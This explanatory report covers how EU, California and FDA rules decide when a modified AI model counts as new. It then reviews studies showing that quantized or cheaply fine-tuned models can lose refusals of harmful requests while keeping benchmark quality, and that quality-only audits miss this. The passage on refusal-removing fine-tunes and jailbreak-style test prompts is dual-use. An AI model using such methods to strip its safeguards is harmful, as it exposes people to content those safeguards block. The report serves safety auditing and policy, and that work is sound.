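Lawmakers define when a changed model counts as new mainly to settle who must keep the audited weights, retest each variant and answer for the result if it goes wrong. A legal definition can therefore depend on who made a change, or on what people use the model for, even when the bytes, computation and outputs are the same. Suppose a developer and a hobbyist each quantize the developer's model with the same tool and settings, and get identical 4-bit files. Under the European Union's rules, the developer's duties extend to its 4-bit file, while the hobbyist normally has none.

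### Changes by the developer and by outsiders

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, such as additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act requires the provider to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

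The Commission says that techniques such as distillation, quantization and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. It therefore uses a broad definition, under which a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it general abilities. Anything done to the model afterwards by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same model. A 4-bit build, a chat version and a patch released a year later would all count as the same model. Google's two sets of 16-bit weights for Gemma 4 31B would too, if both came from the same pre-training run.

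This definition makes the provider's duties last longer. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. The Commission does not assume that test results for one version hold for the next.

Different rules apply when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. The EU AI Act's preamble mentions that people may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when this happens. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that factors other than compute could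 also make a change significant.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. An outsider would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens to reach it. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, with ten passes through the data, uses 5 million tokens, a millionth of those 5 trillion, and ordinary quantization involves no training.

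An outsider who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP instead, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk. For the 8-billion-weight model, this fallback threshold is about seven times lower than the one based on its actual training compute, but the fine-tune's compute is still far below it.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would have covered smaller changes to large models than to small ones.

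An outsider who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the outsider must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. The law firm Clifford Chance notes in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) that the guidelines seem to avoid calling the modified model a new one.

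It is not always obvious who made a change. Many companies let customers upload examples to fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and says control of the weights may be an important factor.

The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

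### When a safety report goes out of date

Providers of models with systemic risk can sign a voluntary code to help show that they comply. In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask each signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report on every such model, explaining why the signatory judges the risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons.

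Under the code, one example of a trigger for updating a model's report is a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, through further training, access to new tools or more compute for each answer. New tools and more compute don't change the weights, so a report can go out of date while the model's hash stays the same. A serious incident involving a similar model can also trigger an update. If the trigger is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish the new report and a full risk assessment before releasing the changed version.

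Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A reference model is normally one that has been through the full risk assessment. To count as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk, a model must meet three conditions:

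- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The model's scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

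Such a model does not need testing by outside evaluators. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has little extra to do for them.

The benchmark condition has only an upper limit, unlike the equivalence tests Singh uses, which also limit how much worse a copy may be. A 4-bit copy that has lost a tenth of its mathematical ability would still pass. That makes sense for a rule about dangerous abilities, but it doesn't assure quality. A copy that has become less likely to refuse harmful requests could also pass if its developer had never checked, because the third condition covers only known differences. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by requiring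 a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information and measurement errors, but they give no figure.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to rank job applicants. The test applies to the whole system, including the model and its surrounding software, instructions and filters. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. A later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

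The changed system then counts as new and needs another assessment. If someone other than the original provider made the change, they become the provider, regardless of how much compute they used.

The EU AI Act can treat identical weights as part of two different systems. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A company that moved audited weights to new software could therefore need a new assessment, even if the hash of the weights still matched.

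Schnurr's hiring example shows how hard it is to decide which changes are substantial modifications. A retailer buys a system that has been through a conformity assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the system to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds in their attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Schnurr considers this a likely substantial modification. It is less clear whether the same would be true if the retailer only retrained the system on last year's applications, lowered the score needed to reach the shortlist, or received an update in which the vendor had replaced the underlying model. Lowering the shortlist score changes no code or training data, but it could still change who gets an interview.

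In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on these questions. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and don't count, modelled on existing EU guidance for medical software.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including employment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in products (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Private companies whose systems are already in service on those dates will have to comply only if they later change the design significantly. This gives them a reason to argue that an update is minor.

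### Approving a change before it happens

A change planned for in the first assessment is not a substantial modification, so a provider can reduce later work by describing future changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of this approach for medical devices that use AI. Congress authorised it in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance two years later.

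To use this route, a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the methods in the plan. For example, a company that sells software for reading scans could list rounding its model to 8 bits, and promise to release the 8-bit version only if it misses at most one more tumour in every hundred than the original on a fixed set of scans.

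Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the Commission's research service, doubt that planning ahead can work for general-purpose models. Nobody can currently predict the most that a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they are sceptical that anyone will be able to soon. The FDA's approach doesn't need such a prediction, because the manufacturer tests each new version before release. But someone must choose the tests and pass marks in advance, which is much easier for software that reads one type of scan than for a chatbot.

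Even a planned change can have effects that nobody assessed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and others use that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic and set thresholds for ward alarms. The provider of the first system retrains it on newer patients, as its plan allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly people but changes what a given score means. The ward alarms may then work less well, although nobody has changed the alarm system and perhaps no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

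### California's undefined threshold

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When a developer releases a new model of this size, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report covering details such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks.

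The law does not define "substantially modified". Each of these large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so two companies could make the same change and face different disclosure requirements. A published criterion binds the company that wrote it, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the company breaks its own framework. Smaller developers of such models must publish transparency reports but not a framework, so they don't have to state a criterion.

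Somebody who fine-tunes another company's model with little compute is not a frontier developer under this law, because that status depends on how much compute a person has used or intends to use in training.

### A 4-bit copy and a safety-removing fine-tune

The table applies each rule to two changes: a 4-bit copy, and a cheap fine-tune that stops the model refusing harmful requests.

| Rule | 4-bit copy | Fine-tune that removes refusals |
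|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, change by the developer | Same model, and the developer's duties continue | Same model, and the developer's duties continue |
| EU guidelines, change by an outsider | Outsider is not a provider | Outsider is probably not a provider, because the compute is far below a third |
| EU code, change by a signatory | New report only if the signatory has reason to think its case for safety no longer holds | New report and full risk assessment before release |
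| EU high-risk systems | New system if the change was unplanned and affects compliance, for example on accuracy | New system if the change was unplanned and the refusals were needed for compliance |
| SB 53, change by a large developer | Depends on the developer's own criterion | Depends on the developer's own criterion |
| FDA change control plan | No new submission if the plan lists the change and the copy passes the tests | Very unlikely to be in a plan, so the manufacturer would probably need a new submission |

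An outsider who removes the refusals from a general-purpose model usually has no new duties as a provider under the EU guidelines or SB 53. The high-risk rules apply only if the model becomes part of a high-risk system.

### For and against counting compute

The main argument for compute thresholds is that they are easy to check. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson called the 10²³ threshold fairly straightforward and said companies should find it easy to apply. The one-third rule for outsiders is also easy to apply, because they can work out the compute before they start, without testing anything or access to the original training data. The Commission wanted to limit the burden on the many companies that have to work out whether they are providers. It expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold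 at present, but says more may do so as people spend more compute on them.

The main argument against the compute threshold is that a change that takes little compute can matter a great deal. The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that an outsider below the threshold has made a significant change, but a rule that depends on such exceptions is harder for outsiders to follow.

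One possible reply is that the original developer should deal with modifications that take little compute. The Commission makes outsiders responsible for large modifications to systemic-risk models partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how those will affect the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of small ones. The code of practice by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks, but only for models with systemic risk, so it doesn't require anyone to run such tests on the 8-billion-weight model.

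Pacchiardi and colleagues explore measuring behaviour instead. They write that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, and leave policymakers to choose the threshold. They say that fine-tuning, pruning and quantization can make a model behave substantially differently, but a new file format or chip cannot if the results are identical.

The first of two measures compares how similarly two versions answer each question, after allowing for agreement expected by chance. Suppose both get 80% of four-option questions right. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of questions, because both would be right on 64% and would choose the same wrong answer on another 1%. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement.

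The second measure, which they prefer for general-purpose models, compares the versions' levels in four broad areas of ability and adds up the sizes of the differences. If the original has levels of 4, 4, 3 and 3 and the changed version has 4, 5, 3 and 2, the distance is 2. If successive patches keep moving each ability in the same direction, their distances add up to the total distance from the original, so a regulator could track gradual drift.

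Neither the one-third rule nor the preferred measure would catch the fine-tune that removes refusals, because it uses little compute and may not change the model's capabilities at all. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can keep its capabilities while its tendencies, and so its risks, change. They suggest adding tendencies to the comparison but leave the details to future work.

The compute used to change a model is a better basis for assigning some of a provider's duties than others. An outsider who uses a third of the original compute has probably used a lot of new data, so it is reasonable to ask for a copyright policy and a summary of that data. But compute is a poor way to decide who should repeat the safety tests, because removing a safeguard can take very little.

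## Whether a quantized model that keeps its quality keeps its safety behaviour

People who compress models usually check them with tests of ability. If a 4-bit copy scores nearly as well as the original, they call it the same model, and anyone relying on a safety audit of the original has to assume that the copy kept its safety behaviour. MLCommons' targets for GPT-OSS 120B, for example, cover mathematics, science and programming, so a copy could meet them all and still refuse far fewer harmful requests than the original.

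The developer of one recent model found that a 4-bit version kept nearly all of the original's quality and refused harmful requests at about the same rate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the BF16 original with an 8-bit version in FP8, a floating-point format, and a 4-bit version in the NVFP4 format. The 4-bit version kept about 99% of the original's median benchmark score. It refused or deflected 88.5% of harmful requests, against 88.9% for the original and 89.7% for the 8-bit version. Audits of other models, however, have found large falls in refusals with no loss of quality.

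### Nine builds that kept their quality and lost refusals

In June 2026, Kadadekar published a direct test of whether models that keep their quality when quantized also keep their safety behaviour. The test used six models with one to seven billion weights, each uncompressed and in a range of GGUF formats from Q8_0 down to Q2_K and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds, for a total of 51 combinations of model and format. Each combination answered 735 prompts on ordinary tasks such as summarizing and coding, and 468 safety prompts on harmful requests, truthfulness and social bias.

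Kadadekar counted a build as a hidden failure if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this definition. The quality figures in the table come from BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference text.

| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
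|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

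The table includes seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The two made from Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. A developer who checked only quality would have approved all nine builds in the table and might have thought that some had improved.

An AI judge also labelled the replies, and by its labels none of the higher-bit GGUF builds (Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M) changed its refusal rate by more than 2.8 points. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after looking at all the safety results, and treats Q5_K_M as the lowest format to consider without special caution.

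Both judges in the study were AI models. The second relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9%, and Kadadekar reports that none of the hidden failures changed category. The size of some failures depends on how they are counted. By the first judge's labels, the largest change was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, both lower than the worst figures in the table. For Q3_K_S it was 8 points, which would put the 3-bit Llama case below the 10-point threshold. For one Mistral build, the judge and a simple search for stock refusal phrases gave refusal rates 65 points apart.

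### Changed answers and changed rates

A fall of 60 points is hard to explain as chance, but a fall of 5 points could come from the ordinary instability of a model's answers. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports a study designed to separate the effect of quantization from that instability. Kaya pre-registered the study, writing down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data they concerned. The study ran every prompt on both the BF16 original and the quantized build and compared the two prompt by prompt.

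The models tested were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, quantized with mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. In one setting, the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written, to test how readily they would continue it. In the other, they received 400 prompts of the kind people write to get around safety training, and wrote the whole reply themselves.

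An 8-bit build was the control, because it predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original. In the first setting, rounding to 8 bits changed the judge's label on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. Singh measured the same kind of churn on ability tests. The rates of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points. For Llama, about 57 of the 562 labels changed, roughly 32 from harmful to harmless and 25 the other way. Kaya ran the same BF16 weights twice for two models and got identical text, so the software was not adding differences of its own.

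The 4-bit builds changed more labels, and in two cases they also changed the share of replies that complied. The table gives this change in percentage points.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model begins its own reply | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get around its training, down from 45.0%.

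The 4-bit Llama build also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, 15.2% against 9.5% for the original, but its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests did not change. So the build seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in that style, without getting better at recognising harm, which would mean the Llama result is not an improvement in safety. Kaya did not preregister this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

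The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which version had written them, and estimated a shift of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Most replies stopped at the study's 128-token limit. The AI judge tended to count a reply only if harmful content had appeared, while Kaya also counted a reply that had clearly started to provide it. Both methods found a shift in the same direction for Qwen, and neither found a significant one in the other two models.

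### Rounding errors against noise of the same size

Rounding to 4 bits changes every weight a little. If a model's refusals are fragile, any change of that size might weaken them, and the cause would be the model's fragility rather than quantization itself. If quantization weakens refusals but other changes of the same size don't, the particular pattern of rounding errors must matter.

Kaya tested this by building versions of the two models that had shifted, each with an artificial error added to the BF16 weights. For example, rounding the four weights used earlier, −0.80, 0.46, 0.36 and 0.07, to 4 bits adds errors of 0, +0.04, +0.04 and +0.03. The mirror-image version subtracts those errors, giving −0.80, 0.42, 0.32 and 0.04. Another version shuffles the errors among weights in the same group. A third replaces them with random values of the same overall size.

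| Error added to the weights | Example errors | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama-3.2-3B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | 0, +0.04, +0.04, +0.03 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | 0, +0.02, +0.02, +0.015 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | 0, +0.08, +0.08, +0.06 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror image | 0, −0.04, −0.04, −0.03 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, average of three | +0.04, 0, +0.03, +0.04 | +0.6 | −4.8 |
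| Random, average of three | any values of the same size | +0.2 | +2.5 |

For each model, the table shows the setting in which its 4-bit build had shifted. The shift grew with the size of the real rounding error and reversed direction when the error was reversed, although neither reversed-error result is significant alone. For Qwen, shuffled and random errors produced shifts that averaged close to zero. This is good evidence that the direction of the shift comes from the particular rounding errors in a build.

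The evidence is weaker for Llama. Its three shuffled versions shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, averaging nearly half the real effect. The random versions shifted in the opposite direction, by up to +6.5 points. With only six draws, part of Llama's shift could still be a general effect of disturbing the model.

Kaya found that two 4-bit builds of one model can differ in safety, as expected if the pattern of errors matters. An AWQ build of Qwen2.5-3B reproduced most of the shift, at +4.8 points, but an AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B did not shift significantly. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M build shifted neither model, though it changed the labels on 15.8% of prompts for Qwen and 11.5% for Llama.

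### Why the audits disagree

The studies by Kadadekar and Kaya both test Llama-3.2-3B quantized with GPTQ. Compared with the unquantized model, Kadadekar's build refused about 21 points less often, while Kaya's complied 5.2 points less often. The two builds came from different software, so their rounding errors differed. The prompts also differed, since Kaya's figure comes from prompts designed to get round safety training. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither study shows which one does.

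The ranking of methods also depends on the original model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) applied four quantization methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. An AI judge labelled the answers to 1,067 questions chosen because a model was likely to decline them.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, answers judged safe | Mistral-7B, answers judged safe |
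|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, a 2-bit AQLM build was safer than a 4-bit QUIP# build, so the number of bits did not determine the safety ranking either.

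Five linguists also labelled answers from several Llama versions, and the AI judge's labels matched the human ones 92% of the time. The linguists rated as safe 90.6% of the original model's answers, 90.8% of those from the 4-bit QUIK version and 78.8% of those from the 2-bit QUIP# version. They marked gibberish and repeated text as errors, which rose from 0.7% of answers for the original to 6.3% for the 2-bit version. A study that labels answers only as "refused" or "complied" has to count these errors as one or the other, which can create an apparent change in safety.

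Some tests measure what a model knows about safety rather than what it does. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama edited to remove its refusals. The linguists rated only 58.7% of its answers safe, but it had the same average score as the original, 73.9%, on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so an audit that used only this test would have found no difference between them.

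Audits also differ in whether they report a change relative to the model's original refusal rate or in percentage points. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than the other four models, but its refusal rate for unethical medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at 4 bits. It lost 17.8% of its refusals, but the fall of 6.6 points would not count as a failure under Kadadekar's 10-point rule. The medical model Meditron-7B lost 28.3% of its refusals, but this was a fall of only about 3 points because it had originally refused 10.2% of requests.

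Averaging over models can hide changes that go in opposite directions. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often models refused requests from a set of 250 safe ones. Across all models, the rate went from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% at 4 bits, but Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell by 15.2.

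### Bias and truthfulness

In studies of social bias, too, average scores stay stable while individual answers change. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 datasets. On one dataset of conversations, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, although the overall score did not change significantly. Low-confidence answers from the original models were three to eleven times as likely to change as high-confidence ones.

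The averages can also hide harm to particular groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% and biased answers about men rose by 7%. An auditor whose finding concerns one group therefore has to test that group again, even if the overall bias score has not changed.

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) measured how the effect grows as the number of bits falls. They used 12,148 questions about people's age, gender, ethnicity, religion or income, where the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". Each model answered every question five times. The table gives the share of questions on which the quantized version chose the stereotyped answer at least once, counting only those on which the BF16 model never chose it.

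| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

The questions were selected because the BF16 model gave no stereotyped answers to them the first time, so five more answers from it would probably have included a few. Some of the 8-bit changes may therefore be sampling noise, but the jump at 3 bits is much too large to be noise. Some answers improved at 3 bits, but more got worse, and the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%.

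Truthfulness seems to hold up better than refusals under 4-bit quantization. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) found that nearly all the 4-bit models it tested could still tell true from false for plain statements, negated ones and pairs joined by "and". A 2-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 40% of its performance. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models* (2024) also found a significant drop in truthfulness at 2 bits with GPTQ, but no consistent trend in social bias.

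### Cheaper checks

Testing every build for safety takes time, so several researchers have looked for a quicker way to spot problems. Perplexity, which developers often measure anyway, is a poor guide. In Rath and Maliakkal's study, perplexity at 4 bits rose by 10.5% for Phi-3.5-mini and by 2.8% for Mistral-7B, yet Mistral gave new stereotyped answers to more of its questions. When Kaya added error to Llama-3.2-3B at half strength, the model's predictions of ordinary text hardly changed, but it was already complying 5.8 points less often. Perplexity can also fail to reveal lost knowledge. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, two 2-bit builds had similar increases in perplexity, 47.6% and 44.7%, but one lost 43.6% of its rare-word definitions and the other 3.6%.

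Inspecting the model's internals has not worked much better so far. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Kadadekar found this direction almost unchanged in every build tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya measured how far each build moved the model's activations along this direction. The real 4-bit errors moved both models the expected way, but so did several builds that behaved like the original.

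The most promising quick check scores how a build's refusals begin and how long they are. A model that refuses reliably tends to open with the same few phrases, while Kadadekar's failing builds used more varied openings and longer refusals. The score flagged all nine hidden failures and one borderline case, and left about half the compressed builds in a low-risk group. However, Kadadekar tuned it on the same 51 combinations and warns that it needs tuning again for other models. It also requires running harmful prompts through the build, so it mostly saves the work of judging the answers.

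### More bits can be further away

The studies so far all start from a 16-bit original, but the audited model is not always the most precise version. Many companies serve models in 8 bits. If an auditor tests one of those services, the 8-bit version is the audited model and the 16-bit weights are the variant.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gives an example of this. It measures whether a model uses its memory of later events when forecasting past ones. The model sees a month's economic data, sometimes with the date and sometimes without, and predicts market movements. If it remembers the 2008 financial crisis, seeing the date should make its forecasts for those months more pessimistic. The main score is how much the date widens the gap in pessimism between crisis months and calm ones.

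The reference version of Qwen3.6-27B was in FP8. Jia also ran the model at two other precisions, and decided in advance to count a version as stable if it and the reference each had a confidence interval that contained the other's score.

| Version | Effect of showing the date (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 (reference) | +19.3 | 10.8 to 28.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +17.2 | 6.6 to 28.0 |
| BF16 | +5.6 | −2.3 to 13.4 |

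The 4-bit version passed and the 16-bit version failed. Two other measures, including the date at which the model's knowledge seemed to end, stayed stable in both. The whole difference came from forecasts made without the date, and the two BF16 runs differed considerably, so Jia treats the result as borderline evidence. The test also doesn't measure safety, but its result is a useful warning against assuming that a finding about an 8-bit version must hold for the more precise original. Rounding to 8 bits and rounding to 4 bits both change a model's 16-bit weights, and the two rounded versions may happen to give similar results on a particular measure.

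The number of bits also leaves out how a format uses them. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights alone and rounded only the KV cache. They counted how many of the original's refusals turned into compliance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures for three 8-bit formats were:

- 0.2% with evenly spaced steps and a scale fitted to the data
- 7.1% in a version of FP8 with three bits for the digits
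- 30.3% in a version of FP8 with two bits for the digits

Between 1 and 2, the FP8 format with two mantissa bits can store only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, while the other FP8 format can store eight values. This measure counts refusals that the model lost but not those it gained, so it overstates the net change if some answers moved the other way. Even so, the 8-bit KV cache that Karvonen and colleagues suggested as a standard for an acceptable difference is a doubtful one unless the auditor also names the format.

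### Large models

The three refusal audits, by Kadadekar, Kaya, and Kharinaev and colleagues, tested no model with more than eight billion weights. Studies of larger models have mostly covered other questions. *Quantized but Deceptive?* includes models with 70 and 72 billion weights, and so does *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models*, according to Kharinaev and colleagues' review of earlier work. Both papers are about truthfulness or bias. Xu and colleagues measured refusals in models of up to 72 billion weights, but did not round the weights.

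Their results suggest that larger models keep their refusals at lower precision than smaller ones, but still lose them if precision falls far enough. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while a related model with 24 billion weights was unaffected. With a 2-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4%. For bias, Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models between 0.5 and 14 billion weights. Size helped more consistently with knowledge in *Saying, Not Knowing*, where the larger model kept more of its rare-word definitions in five of six model families. A large model's size could therefore protect its test scores at low precision more than its safety behaviour.

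This makes Beam's figures valuable, but they come from the developer and combine every type of harm, so a rise in refusals for one type could hide a fall for another. An independent, prompt-by-prompt comparison of refusals in a large model's 16-bit and 4-bit versions would answer the question much better.

### Which precision changes are minor

Rounding 16-bit weights to 8 bits is the only change that several independent studies support treating as minor. In Hua and colleagues' study, 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the four 4-bit methods. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that bias usually stayed close to the original model's at 8 bits. Bias changed most with 3-bit weights and with 4-bit weights combined with 8-bit intermediate results. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations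 of Quantized Small Language Models* reports that 8-bit rounding did not significantly change how often models wrongly refused safe requests, and the largest 8-bit change was 3.6 points.

"Minor" here means that rates stay within a few points. Kaya's intervals for the change in compliance of Llama-3.2-3B with its own replies were −3.8 to +1.0 points for the mlx-lm 8-bit build and −5.0 to −0.5 for llama.cpp's Q8_0. An auditor with a 5-point margin could accept both builds, but one with a 2-point margin would need more data. Individual answers can change even at 8 bits, so a finding that the model refused a specific request needs to be checked again.

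Six-bit and 5-bit GGUF weights are probably minor changes too, but the evidence on refusals comes from one study of six small models. Q4_K_M did well in both Kadadekar's and Kaya's studies, so it is a better choice than the other 4-bit formats. But two Q4_K_M files of one model can hold different weights, so each build still needs its own safety test, as does every other 4-bit build and any change to the precision of the KV cache. At 3 bits and below, an auditor should expect the safety behaviour to have changed until a test shows otherwise.

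## Whether a small change to the weights is a small change in behaviour

Quantization changes almost every weight, but someone patching a model can often keep the change small. If they could also prove that the change was small, an auditor might treat the patched model as the one already audited, without repeating every test.

There is a good case for limiting how far a model's weights can move from the audited ones before it counts as a different model. A behavioural test covers only the prompts in it, while a limit on the weights applies to every prompt. Training a model on the test questions can raise its score, but it can't bring the weights closer to the audited ones. Like the EU's one-third compute rule, a weight limit uses the size of a change as a stand-in for its importance, but it measures the change itself instead of the computation used to make it. For a given prompt, a model's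 scores for the next token normally vary smoothly with its weights, so a small enough change to the weights will barely change the scores. The case for a limit therefore depends on whether real patches are that small.

### Proving that a patch stayed within limits

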